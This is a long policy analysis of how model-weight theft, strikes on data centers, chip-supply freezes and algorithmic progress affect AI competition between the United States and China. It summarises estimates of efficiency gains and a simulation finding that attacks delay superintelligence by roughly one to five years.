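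Stealing the model lets the rival do 300 more tasks a day. A strike doesn't increase the rival's output, but it cuts the leader's by 3,600 tasks a day. A country that mainly wants AI for its own economy and army would gain more from stealing the model, while one that mainly cares about its gap with the leader would gain more from the strike.

The rival could gain less from theft if the leader's model is bigger. If the stolen model needed twice as much compute per task, the rival could attempt only half as many tasks, and its 15 units would complete 450 a day, fewer than the 600 they completed with its own model. The rival would then save the stolen model for problems its own couldn't solve.

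Retaliation in kind restores the five-to-one ratio, as in the earlier example, so it cancels the gain from a strike but not the gain from theft. The rival would still have the stolen weights if it kept a copy somewhere safe, but with 3 units left it would complete only 180 tasks a day.

Relative standing also depends on how fast each side improves. After a theft, the leader still has five times as many chips for research and can train a better model than the one stolen. Recently, a leading model has stayed clearly in front for only about three months, so the rival might soon have to steal again. A freeze on new chips would give the rival longer. After a strike, the two sides would have equal numbers of chips for research, and the leader's remaining edge would be its methods and experienced staff. If the rival had also stolen the methods, much of that edge would be gone.

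### Whether easy theft makes strikes less likely

In his review of the arguments about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, Delaney lists the possibility of stealing model weights among the reasons to doubt that China would attack American data centers. If China could keep stealing weights even while AI was rapidly speeding up AI development, the United States might never get far enough ahead to dominate China. China would then have no need to risk a war.

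Delaney also objects that China's shortage of compute might stop it from competing even with the same models. In the four-case table, a rival with the stolen model still completes only a fifth as many tasks as the leader. If the rival fears being outproduced by millions of AI workers or outpaced in research, most of its reason for fear remains after the theft.

The opposite view is that theft makes strikes more attractive. Before a theft, the rival could destroy 80% of the leader's chips and still be behind, because the leader would have the better model. Once the rival had stolen that model, the same strike would make them equal, because the only large difference left would be hardware, which missiles can destroy.

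This argument is weaker for a rival that expects retaliation. After strikes by both sides, the rival would complete 180 tasks a day with the stolen model instead of 900, and the leader would still complete five times as many as the rival. Even with the stolen model, a strike benefits the rival only if it can protect its own clusters or escape retaliation.

A rival that relies on copying also has a reason to leave the leader's clusters alone, since they produce the next model it hopes to copy. That reason would be weaker in a freeze, because new models would probably come more slowly. Delaney estimates a roughly 60% chance that China would act to delay American AI by at least six months if it expected to lose nearly all its power otherwise, counting cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missiles. He adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already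 fighting over Taiwan, so the war that caused the freeze might remove another restraint.

The effect of theft is much clearer for the side with more chips. If the United States stole China's breakthrough model in Stokes's scenario, it would have the best system and five times as many chips as China to run it on. Bombing Chinese data centers would then add little except the risk of nuclear war. Easy theft therefore makes a strike by the side with more chips less attractive, provided the theft happens in time.

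On this reasoning, very good security could make a rival more fearful, because it could neither steal the leader's models nor see how far they have advanced. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work might oppose raising laboratories to security level 5, because rivals that can see inside a project and might be able to disrupt it by cyberattack would have less reason to escalate to missiles. People who want the United States to race ahead would rather harden the data centers and threaten severe retaliation. But weaker security also lets in thieves who aren't interested in deterrence, including criminals and other governments.

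## Whether better algorithms can replace lost chips

A country that loses most of its chips and can't buy more might still recover if its researchers learn to train models with less compute. Most estimates suggest that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold each year, which in theory is fast enough to make up for a very damaging strike before a freeze ends. But rivals improve their methods too, and researchers need chips to test new ones.

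### Effective compute and the time to recover

Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If better methods double efficiency, a cluster can train a model that would have needed twice as many chips before.

Suppose a country loses a fraction f of its chips and gets no new ones, while A grows by a factor g each year. After t years its effective compute is (1 − f)C × A × gᵗ. It is back where it started when this equals C × A, which means that gᵗ = 1/(1 − f). Taking logarithms gives:

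t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

A country that lost 75% of its chips would need algorithms four times as efficient to make up for the loss. That would take about 1.3 years (ln 4/ln 3) if efficiency tripled each year, and about 0.8 years if it grew sixfold a year.

| Share of chips lost | Efficiency needed | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 | Years at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
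| 75% | 4 times | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 5 times | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The leader in the earlier example lost 80% of its chips. At any of these rates, it would regain its old effective compute within a year and a half without new chips.

Recovering through better algorithms only returns a country to the effective compute it had on the day of the strike. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, the product of a 1.5-fold gain from better hardware, a 2.5-fold gain from more spending on hardware and a 3-fold gain from better algorithms. A freeze on new chips would leave only the 3-fold gain. If a country took 1.3 years to get back to its old level, it would have reached about 18 times that level over the same period in normal times.

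### How fast the methods improve

The 3-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 language-model results on two standard text-prediction tests, covering 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8-fold, a year. This estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later rounds that reward it for good answers. It also assumes that every developer had equally good techniques at any one time. In Epoch AI's post, one of the paper's authors calls that assumption clearly false and accepts a critic's point that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

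Tests also wear out. Once every good model scores near 100%, a test can't show any more progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then fitted this equation:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the ability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. The three such families found, all from Meta's Llama series, had an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year of that improvement through compute alone would take about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

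The estimate ranges from 1-fold a year, meaning no progress, to 50-fold, mostly because k depends on just 12 models. Using only Llama 2 gives 4-fold, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and his co-authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

In their results, leading models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, and about 0.3 of that would have come from better methods even with no growth in training compute. If methods kept improving at the old pace, a freeze would therefore cut progress by a little under half. That is close to the halving assumed earlier, under which a saved model kept its rank for 16 months.

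The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the least compute that models from 2023 to 2025 used to reach each level of ability, and measures how fast that minimum fell. It fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and a commenter took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had inflated the results. Removing both lowered the 60-fold figure to 44-fold and left the other at 16-fold. The two sides still made similar forecasts for the following year, of about 13-fold and 20-fold.

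Epoch AI's post puts the published estimates, with their error bars, anywhere from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own guess is about 10-fold.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain a year | Years to make good a 75% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, mostly pre-training | About 6-fold (1 to 50) | 0.8 |
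| Epoch AI, author's guess | All training | About 10-fold (2 to 50) | 0.6 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 16- to 60-fold | 0.3–0.5 |

MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures the catch-up rate, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A developer can match an existing model with less compute by training on its answers, copying published techniques, or knowing that the thing is possible. None of this helps much in building a model better than any that exists. A country that had saved its weights would want a better model than its old one, so the lower estimates are the better guide to its recovery. The catch-up rate matters more for a rival trying to match the leader. It also matters for governments that hope to control AI by monitoring large clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that continued progress would let small, unmonitored clusters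 train dangerous models.

More efficient training doesn't get more work out of a model that a country already has. But methods for running models are also improving. MIRI's post cites an estimate by Gundlach and others that they become about 3 times as efficient each year, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. At that rate, a country that had lost 80% of its chips could do as much AI work as before in about a year and a half.

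### Gains that both sides share

These recovery times compare a country with its own past. Its standing against a rival depends on the ratio between them:

E(leader)/E(rival) = C(leader)/C(rival) × A(leader)/A(rival)

If both countries' methods improve equally, neither the last term nor the ratio changes. In the earlier example, a strike during a freeze left the leader and its rival with 15 units of chips each. If both then made their methods six times as efficient in a year, each would have 90 units of effective compute. The leader would have more than the 75 it had before the strike, but its fivefold lead over the rival would be gone. To restore that lead through methods alone, the leader's methods would have to become five times as efficient as the rival's.

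Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability. They separated the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. Progress shared by the whole field over the period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in training compute, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, measured from the middle of their first group of releases to the middle of their last.

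Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as the small developers in their sample, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much, so a private advantage of five-to-one is clearly possible. But the big differences were mainly among smaller models, where good methods can make up for size. For the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The researchers conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

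The best early model in their data is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4 when Llama 2 came out, so the data may overstate how much the very best developers owed to bigger training runs. The data also end before most of today's models, which developers train much more heavily on rewards, so private methods might count for more now.

A freeze caused by a war might also make more algorithmic progress private. Progress spreads through published papers, open models and researchers who change employers, and governments would probably restrict all three. Each side's discoveries would then change the ratio between the two sides, at least until the other side stole them or made them independently.

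Algorithmic progress shared with a rival would still be very useful to a country that needs a system for a particular job, such as finding flaws in its own software. The country would regain that ability on fewer chips, whatever its rival did. Shared progress would fail to help only if the country's aim were to be ahead of its rival.

### Research needs chips too

The recovery formula holds g constant, which assumes that researchers could keep finding better methods at the same pace with a quarter of their chips. Whether they could depends on how far skilled work can replace experiments.

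Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and compute can substitute for each other from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If the companies responded by using a lot more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

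"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" uses two models to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The simpler model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that a country short of chips could make up for much of the loss with more researchers. The other model counts experiments instead of raw compute, and each experiment has to be close in size to the company's best model. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. If the true value is zero, a country couldn't replace lost experiments with researchers at all.

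The data are too limited to choose between the two, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that OpenAI's research used far more compute than its final training runs that year.

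Other evidence favours the pessimistic model. A University of Chicago team's review found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

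Recovery takes much longer if research slows in proportion to the chips available for it. OpenAI splits its chips roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If it lost 75% of them and gave the rest to research, it would have half its old research compute. The logarithm of A would then grow at half its old rate, doubling the recovery time to about 2.5 years at g = 3. If OpenAI instead kept the same split, research would run at a quarter of its old speed.

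| Speed of research after a 75% loss | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 | Years at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Half | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| A quarter | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

Any simulation of a strike has to assume a pace of algorithmic progress, and the choice can change the answer by years. The lower rows may be too pessimistic, because developers would cancel their least promising experiments first, and teams running many experiments at once often duplicate one another's work. Halving the compute might therefore slow progress by less than half. But at g = 3, even half speed means that recovery takes longer than a two-year freeze.

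Some of the progress that researchers credit to better methods may have come from larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without individual improvements from the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM, the type of network that preceded transformers. Even after adding outside estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, while the 2024 estimate by Ho and his co-authors implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

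Much of the missing gain appeared in experiments that trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, from about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs to about 350-fold, by extrapolation, at the scale of 2023. A better balance between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes accounted for 88% of the explained gains, measured in logarithms.

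The transformer's advantage grew between 2017 and 2023 just because developers trained bigger models. In a freeze, they couldn't keep scaling up for long, and these gains would stop. The yearly rates estimated above would then overstate progress for a country with a fixed stock of chips, and overstate it even more for one that had just lost most of them. Gundlach and colleagues also think researchers with little compute may overlook the best new methods, because these can look unimpressive in small tests.

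If that is right, even a method that everyone knows helps the side with more chips most. Mertens and his co-authors found hints of the opposite, that developers of smaller models use compute more efficiently, but the result wasn't statistically significant. The largest experiment behind the scale argument used only about 10¹⁸ calculations, so the 2023 figures extend the pattern to about 10,000 times that scale. They also leave out training on rewards.

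Better data could be more promising than new algorithms for a country short of chips. Epoch AI suggests that cleaner and more carefully chosen training data, much of it written by other models, may explain more of recent progress than new algorithms do, and notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. DistilBERT is an early example of a model trained to imitate another. It kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model while using 3% of the compute needed to train the original. A country that still had its best model could use it to teach smaller models that do more work on each surviving chip, though this wouldn't give it a better model than the one it had saved.

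### When AI does the research

AI systems already do part of the research on better algorithms, so a country might hope that they would find enough efficiency gains to make up for its lost chips. In the strongest version of this idea, AI systems improve the algorithms, which lets more of these systems run on the same chips, and progress speeds up with no new hardware. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, if one is possible, hardware limits won't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

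AI researchers also run on chips, but they need relatively few. At the rates worked out earlier, ten thousand of them would take 8 to 91 racks of Blackwell chips, depending on how much text they handled, or at most about 6,600 chips. A country that had lost 80% of a large stock could easily spare that many.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four things that could run short when AI improves AI: people for the tasks that AI can't do, compute for experiments, compute to run the AI researchers, and compute to train the next model. Three of the four are shortages of chips. Ten thousand AI systems doing research would soon have more ideas than a country that had lost chips could test.

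Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models what an intelligence explosion would need to sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and people. AI has to be able to do a growing share of research tasks, and each chip has to yield a growing amount of research. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If AI only learns more tasks, the same chips are spread across more tasks and do less of each.

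For efficiency, the test is whether doubling all the research ever done more than doubles the research that a chip can produce. Tadepalli writes this return as:

r = λη/β

Here λ is how much extra effort speeds up progress, η is how strongly better technology raises research output per chip, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If r is above 1, each round of progress speeds up the next, while if r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

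Tadepalli's central estimate of r is 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for the growing range of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is therefore more likely to hold the process back. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The answer to this question therefore also depends largely on whether methods improve 3-fold or 20-fold a year, which is unsettled.

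Even 49% is probably too high for a country under a freeze. Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out those needed for experiments and training. In Whitfill and Wu's model, which includes experiments, an explosion is implausible if compute and research labour can't replace each other. AI researchers might escape that limit by learning much more than people do from small experiments, but nobody has yet shown that they can. Epoch AI's post leans against an explosion because of such limits, but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

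The value of r doesn't depend on how many chips a country has, so in Tadepalli's model a strike would slow a self-sustaining process without ending it. A strike would hurt research more as AI takes over more of the work, because it would spare most human researchers but destroy much of an AI workforce along with the computers. The rival with more working chips would then have more researchers too.

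## What a simulation of strikes on data centers found

Chip losses, lost deliveries and slower research affect one another, so estimates of each one alone can mislead. In 2026 a researcher combined them in a simulation of attacks on American and Chinese AI compute. In the simulation, destroying chips delayed a country's progress to superintelligence by roughly one to five years, even when the attacks were very large.

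### How the simulation works

The calculation starts from a milestone, the effective compute a country needs to train a particular kind of model. The researcher took two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. One is for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and the other is for superintelligence.

The simulation then forecasts each country's chips. It takes world growth from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and each country's share and the concentration of its chips from Epoch AI's data on clusters and data centers. China's share of world compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that its legal imports, smuggling and use of rented foreign chips shrink.

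Chips also affect software progress, because more compute lets developers run more experiments and, increasingly, more AI systems that design experiments. An attack therefore removes chips and also slows the search for methods that could make up for their loss. The simulation takes this link between compute and software from the AI Futures Project's model of software progress.

Software matters so much because the milestones are far away. The researcher's example is a system that would need 10 billion times GPT-4's effective compute. More and better hardware would probably supply no more than a 1,000-fold gain by 2030, so better methods would have to supply the remaining 10-million-fold gain.

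To simulate an attack, the researcher replaced the forecast stock of chips with a smaller one and recalculated when the country would reach the milestone. The delay is the difference between the new date and the original one. Across runs, the researcher varied the share of chips destroyed, whether the attack also hit chip production, whether attacks continued, and whether the government then pooled the surviving chips.

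### Attacks on chips, on production and on both

Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute, and nothing else, caused very little delay. Each year's deliveries are larger than the last, so new chips soon make up most of the stock even if the old ones survive. This assumes the country keeps building at the planned rate.

An attack on chip production alone had a peak effect nearly ten times as large. The researcher assumed it would remove more than 90% of future compute for years. It would hurt the United States most, though China would also lose chips it might have smuggled. The effect shrank as the country got closer to the milestone, because it already had most of the chips it needed in place.

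Some simple arithmetic reproduces this pattern, though not the simulation's own figures. Suppose a country's stock starts at 1 and grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace, and ignore software for now. After t years the stock would be:

- 2.5ᵗ with no attack
- 2.5ᵗ − 0.9 if an attack destroyed 90% of the original chips
- 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.5ᵗ if it cut production by 90%
- 0.1 × 2.5ᵗ if it did both

The table shows how much later the country would reach a given stock of chips.

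| Time to the milestone without an attack | 90% of chips destroyed | Production cut by 90% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | 14 months | 30 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| 2 years | 2 months | 28 months | 30 months |
| 3 years | Under 1 month | 29 months | 30 months |

With both attacks, the country always has a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have. If chips grow 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes ln 10/ln 2.5, or about 2.5 years, so the country's chip stock stays about that far behind. In the simulation, too, the combined attack kept the delay from shrinking as the milestone approached, though it didn't raise the peak delay much.

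The combined case matters most here because it is the closest to a strike during a frozen chip supply. But if the freeze has already started, production has already been lost, and the strike adds only the difference between the last two columns. That difference is 16 months when the milestone is three months away but only 6 of the 30 months when it is a year away, so the freeze causes most of the harm when the milestone is far off.

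The simulated scenario differs from a freeze. The researcher assumed that production would stay down for years, but a blockade might end after one year, and deliveries would then resume before the full delay had built up. However, a freeze with no deliveries at all would be worse than a 90% cut.

The largest delays came from repeated attacks, which destroyed 90% of the chips at the start and then 90% of the new chips that came into service each month. With production also down by 90%, only about 1% of normal deliveries would survive. Each chip adds more to research when there are fewer of them, so further losses slow research more as the stock approaches zero. Keeping up these attacks would mean striking a nuclear power's territory every month for years.

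### Putting the surviving chips in one project

A country under attack would change how it uses its chips. The researcher modelled a government that gives its leading AI company 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of everything built later. The company then uses all its compute for research and training, including the 37% that had been serving customers. These changes nearly cancelled the delay from the combined attack.

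An attack could destroy 90% of a country's AI compute and still leave its leading project with as much for research as before. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If customers used 37% of them, about 1.07 million were left for research and training. The United States as a whole had about 12 million. If an attack destroyed 90% of those, 1.2 million would survive. If the leading project then received 90% of the survivors, it would have 1.08 million, about as many as OpenAI had for this work before the attack.

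If chip production stopped but existing chips survived, the same pooling policy would give the project 10.8 million H100-equivalents, ten times what it had. The researcher warns that an attack on supply could therefore backfire. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, meant to slow American AI, might frighten Washington into pooling the country's chips and leave the leading American developer with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

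The calculation overstates the defender's position in a freeze with no deliveries at all. The project would still have 1.08 million H100-equivalents a year later, compared with 2.7 million under normal growth.

The simulation also treats pooled chips as if they could all work together. Scattered chips of different generations can run separate experiments and generate practice answers, but they are hard to use for one large training run. A government would need time to take them from the companies that own them and the customers who rent them. Nearly complete recovery is therefore the defender's best case.

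If the United States lost 90% of its chips and transferred 90% of those left, the rest of the country would have 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the original stock. The transfer would protect the country's best model and its rate of improvement, but the country would give up nearly all the other work its AI could do. A government that also needed AI for its army, hospitals and banks would probably transfer less.

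### One to five years

Overall, the researcher estimates that strikes would delay superintelligence by about one to five years. No attack in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, so the longest delays presumably come from earlier attacks. None of the scenarios stopped a determined country permanently, because it could build new clusters, concentrate its surviving hardware and train with better methods.

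Timing makes it hard to use the threat of strikes as a deterrent. Early strikes do the most damage, but at that stage there is little evidence that the rival's project is dangerous enough to justify a war. By the time the evidence is strong, many of the chips are already running.

The estimated delay assumes that the government would pay for the planned construction if necessary, because private investors would be reluctant to put billions of dollars into buildings that a rival might bomb. Without that funding, the delay would be longer. The simulation also takes the percentage of compute destroyed as given and doesn't model how easily an attacker could destroy it. The researcher expected a serious attempt to involve at least several dozen targets, and thought a Chinese first strike on the United States almost infeasible, because China would have more to destroy and less ability to reach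 it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Losing 90% of a country's chips without replacement is a tenfold cut, so by this rough rule it would set the country back one to two years, near the lower end of the simulated range. The rule applies to normal times, and a country at war could be set back further.

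### Delay is not the same as falling behind

The simulation measures how late a country reaches a fixed milestone, which doesn't settle which country is ahead. Suppose the leader would reach a milestone in three years and its rival in four:

| Delay to the leader | Delay to the rival | Who gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Leader, by one year |
| 2 years | None | Rival, by one year |
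| 2 years | 1 year | Both at the same time |
| 2 years | 2 years | Leader, by one year |

After a two-year delay, the leader can lose the lead, end up tied or keep its lead, depending on how much its rival is also delayed. An attack on chip production might lead to a tie, since China can make some complete chips of its own and the United States few or none. Retaliation in kind could let the leader keep its one-year lead.

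The simulation does not model retaliation, though the researcher expected a Chinese attack to provoke a proportional American response that would leave China further behind than before. It also leaves out theft. A rival that could steal the leader's models would reach a milestone soon after the leader, so attacking the leader's clusters would delay both. Because an attack would leave saved weights intact, a country could be delayed by years in reaching a milestone and still hold the best model in the world.

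The measure fits the concern behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a government that fears a rival's superintelligence cares about when it will arrive. It would be of little use to a government that wants to know whether its intelligence agency will have better AI than its rival's next year.

### How much depends on software

The assumed pace of software progress can change the delay by more than a year. In the simple arithmetic above, the combined attack delayed the country by 30 months when methods didn't improve. If methods made training three times as efficient each year, effective compute would normally grow 7.5-fold a year, and the country could make up a tenfold loss in ln 10/ln 7.5 years, or about 14 months. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, it would take about 9 months.

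Those figures assume that research continues at full speed without most of its chips. If the attack halved the pace of the threefold gains, a country one year from the milestone would reach it 23 months late instead of 14.

Forecasts are much higher for a world in which AI does the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median forecast of million-fold growth in effective compute in the first year after AI fully takes over a company's AI research. At that rate, a tenfold loss of compute would set progress back only about two months, if the AI researchers could keep up the pace on the remaining chips. The simulation's finding that attacks can't prevent superintelligence depends on progress of this general kind, with software improving so fast that a hardware shortage can't hold it back for long.

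Such forecasts change quickly. Within three months of publishing its model, the AI Futures Project moved up its dates for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, a shift of about a year and a half, which is as long as some of the simulated delays.

The simulation may overstate the benefit of software. It assumes that an efficiency gain helps equally at every size of training run, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains shrink in smaller runs. The true delay could therefore be longer.

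### More than chips

The simulation covers only attacks on compute. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) covers everything a country needs to build AI, listing chips, electricity, water, training data and skilled workers, and maps the causal links among them.

When growing AI use causes a shortage of chips, electricity or water, the country invests in more, and the new capacity arrives after a delay. The delays differ, so a country with plenty of chips can still stall because it lacks the electricity to run them or the water to cool them. A rival can try to reduce any of these inputs while building up its own. The simulated delays could be too short, since replacement chips are useless without power.

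But Clancy and Naugle have not yet turned their diagram into a numerical simulation, so the diagram can't show how long any of these delays would be or which input matters most. They also leave out improvements in training efficiency, which considerably limit the delays in the simulation of strikes. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that some of their values are assumptions, such as that it takes five leading models to reach each new generation of ability.

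The paper's proposed measure of national power combines total compute with counts of leading models in the newest generation, the last three generations and all generations. The paper compares this to air power, where a small fleet of fifth-generation fighters would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. The comparison favours a better model over a bigger stock of chips, but the paper gives no rate at which one makes up for the other. The measure therefore can't show whether a country that kept its best model and lost most of its chips would still be ahead.

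### Whether sabotage can hold a project back

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt the power of sabotage, though they did not run a simulation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they point out that a country can rebuild its data centers or move its training elsewhere, and that a determined military project might put its clusters underground. Delaney mentored the researcher who built the simulation, so the paper's agreement with the simulation is not fully independent.

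A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that all large-scale AI development is vulnerable now because it needs so much compute in one place, and that countries should work to keep it vulnerable. The commenter also counted weight theft as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between countries.

In his later review, Delaney writes that underground sites and training spread over many places might let the United States carry on, but building them would take time and money, and China might catch up in the meantime. An attacker could also claim to have tampered with a training run, whether or not it had, and leave the owner unable to trust the finished model with military work. A simulation that counts chips can't capture that harm. Delaney thinks a determined China could disrupt American AI somewhat effectively without nuclear weapons.

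MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably delay a rival's AI project but not stop it. Developers monitor their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Attacks on hardware are also unlikely to reach all of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips are spread over many sites, come in several designs and belong to different companies, which could cut the power once they noticed an attack. The essay also describes strategy games its author has seen, in which players sabotaged each other's AI projects. Espionage, cyberattacks and even missile strikes did not halt AI development in any of these games, though the essay acknowledges that the sample is limited.

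*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that some advances don't depend on large clusters in particular places, so attacks on clusters seem unlikely to stop them. Better algorithms are the obvious example, though researchers still need chips to test them.

Most of these doubts rest on the victim's ability to replace what it lost. The researcher behind the simulation also concluded that preventing the victim from replacing its chips is harder for an attacker than destroying them. A freeze would do much of that for the attacker. The victim could still move its training to a surviving cluster or use its remaining chips more efficiently, but it could not get new chips for a rebuilt data center. Sabotage would therefore probably work better in a freeze than these critics expect it to in normal times.
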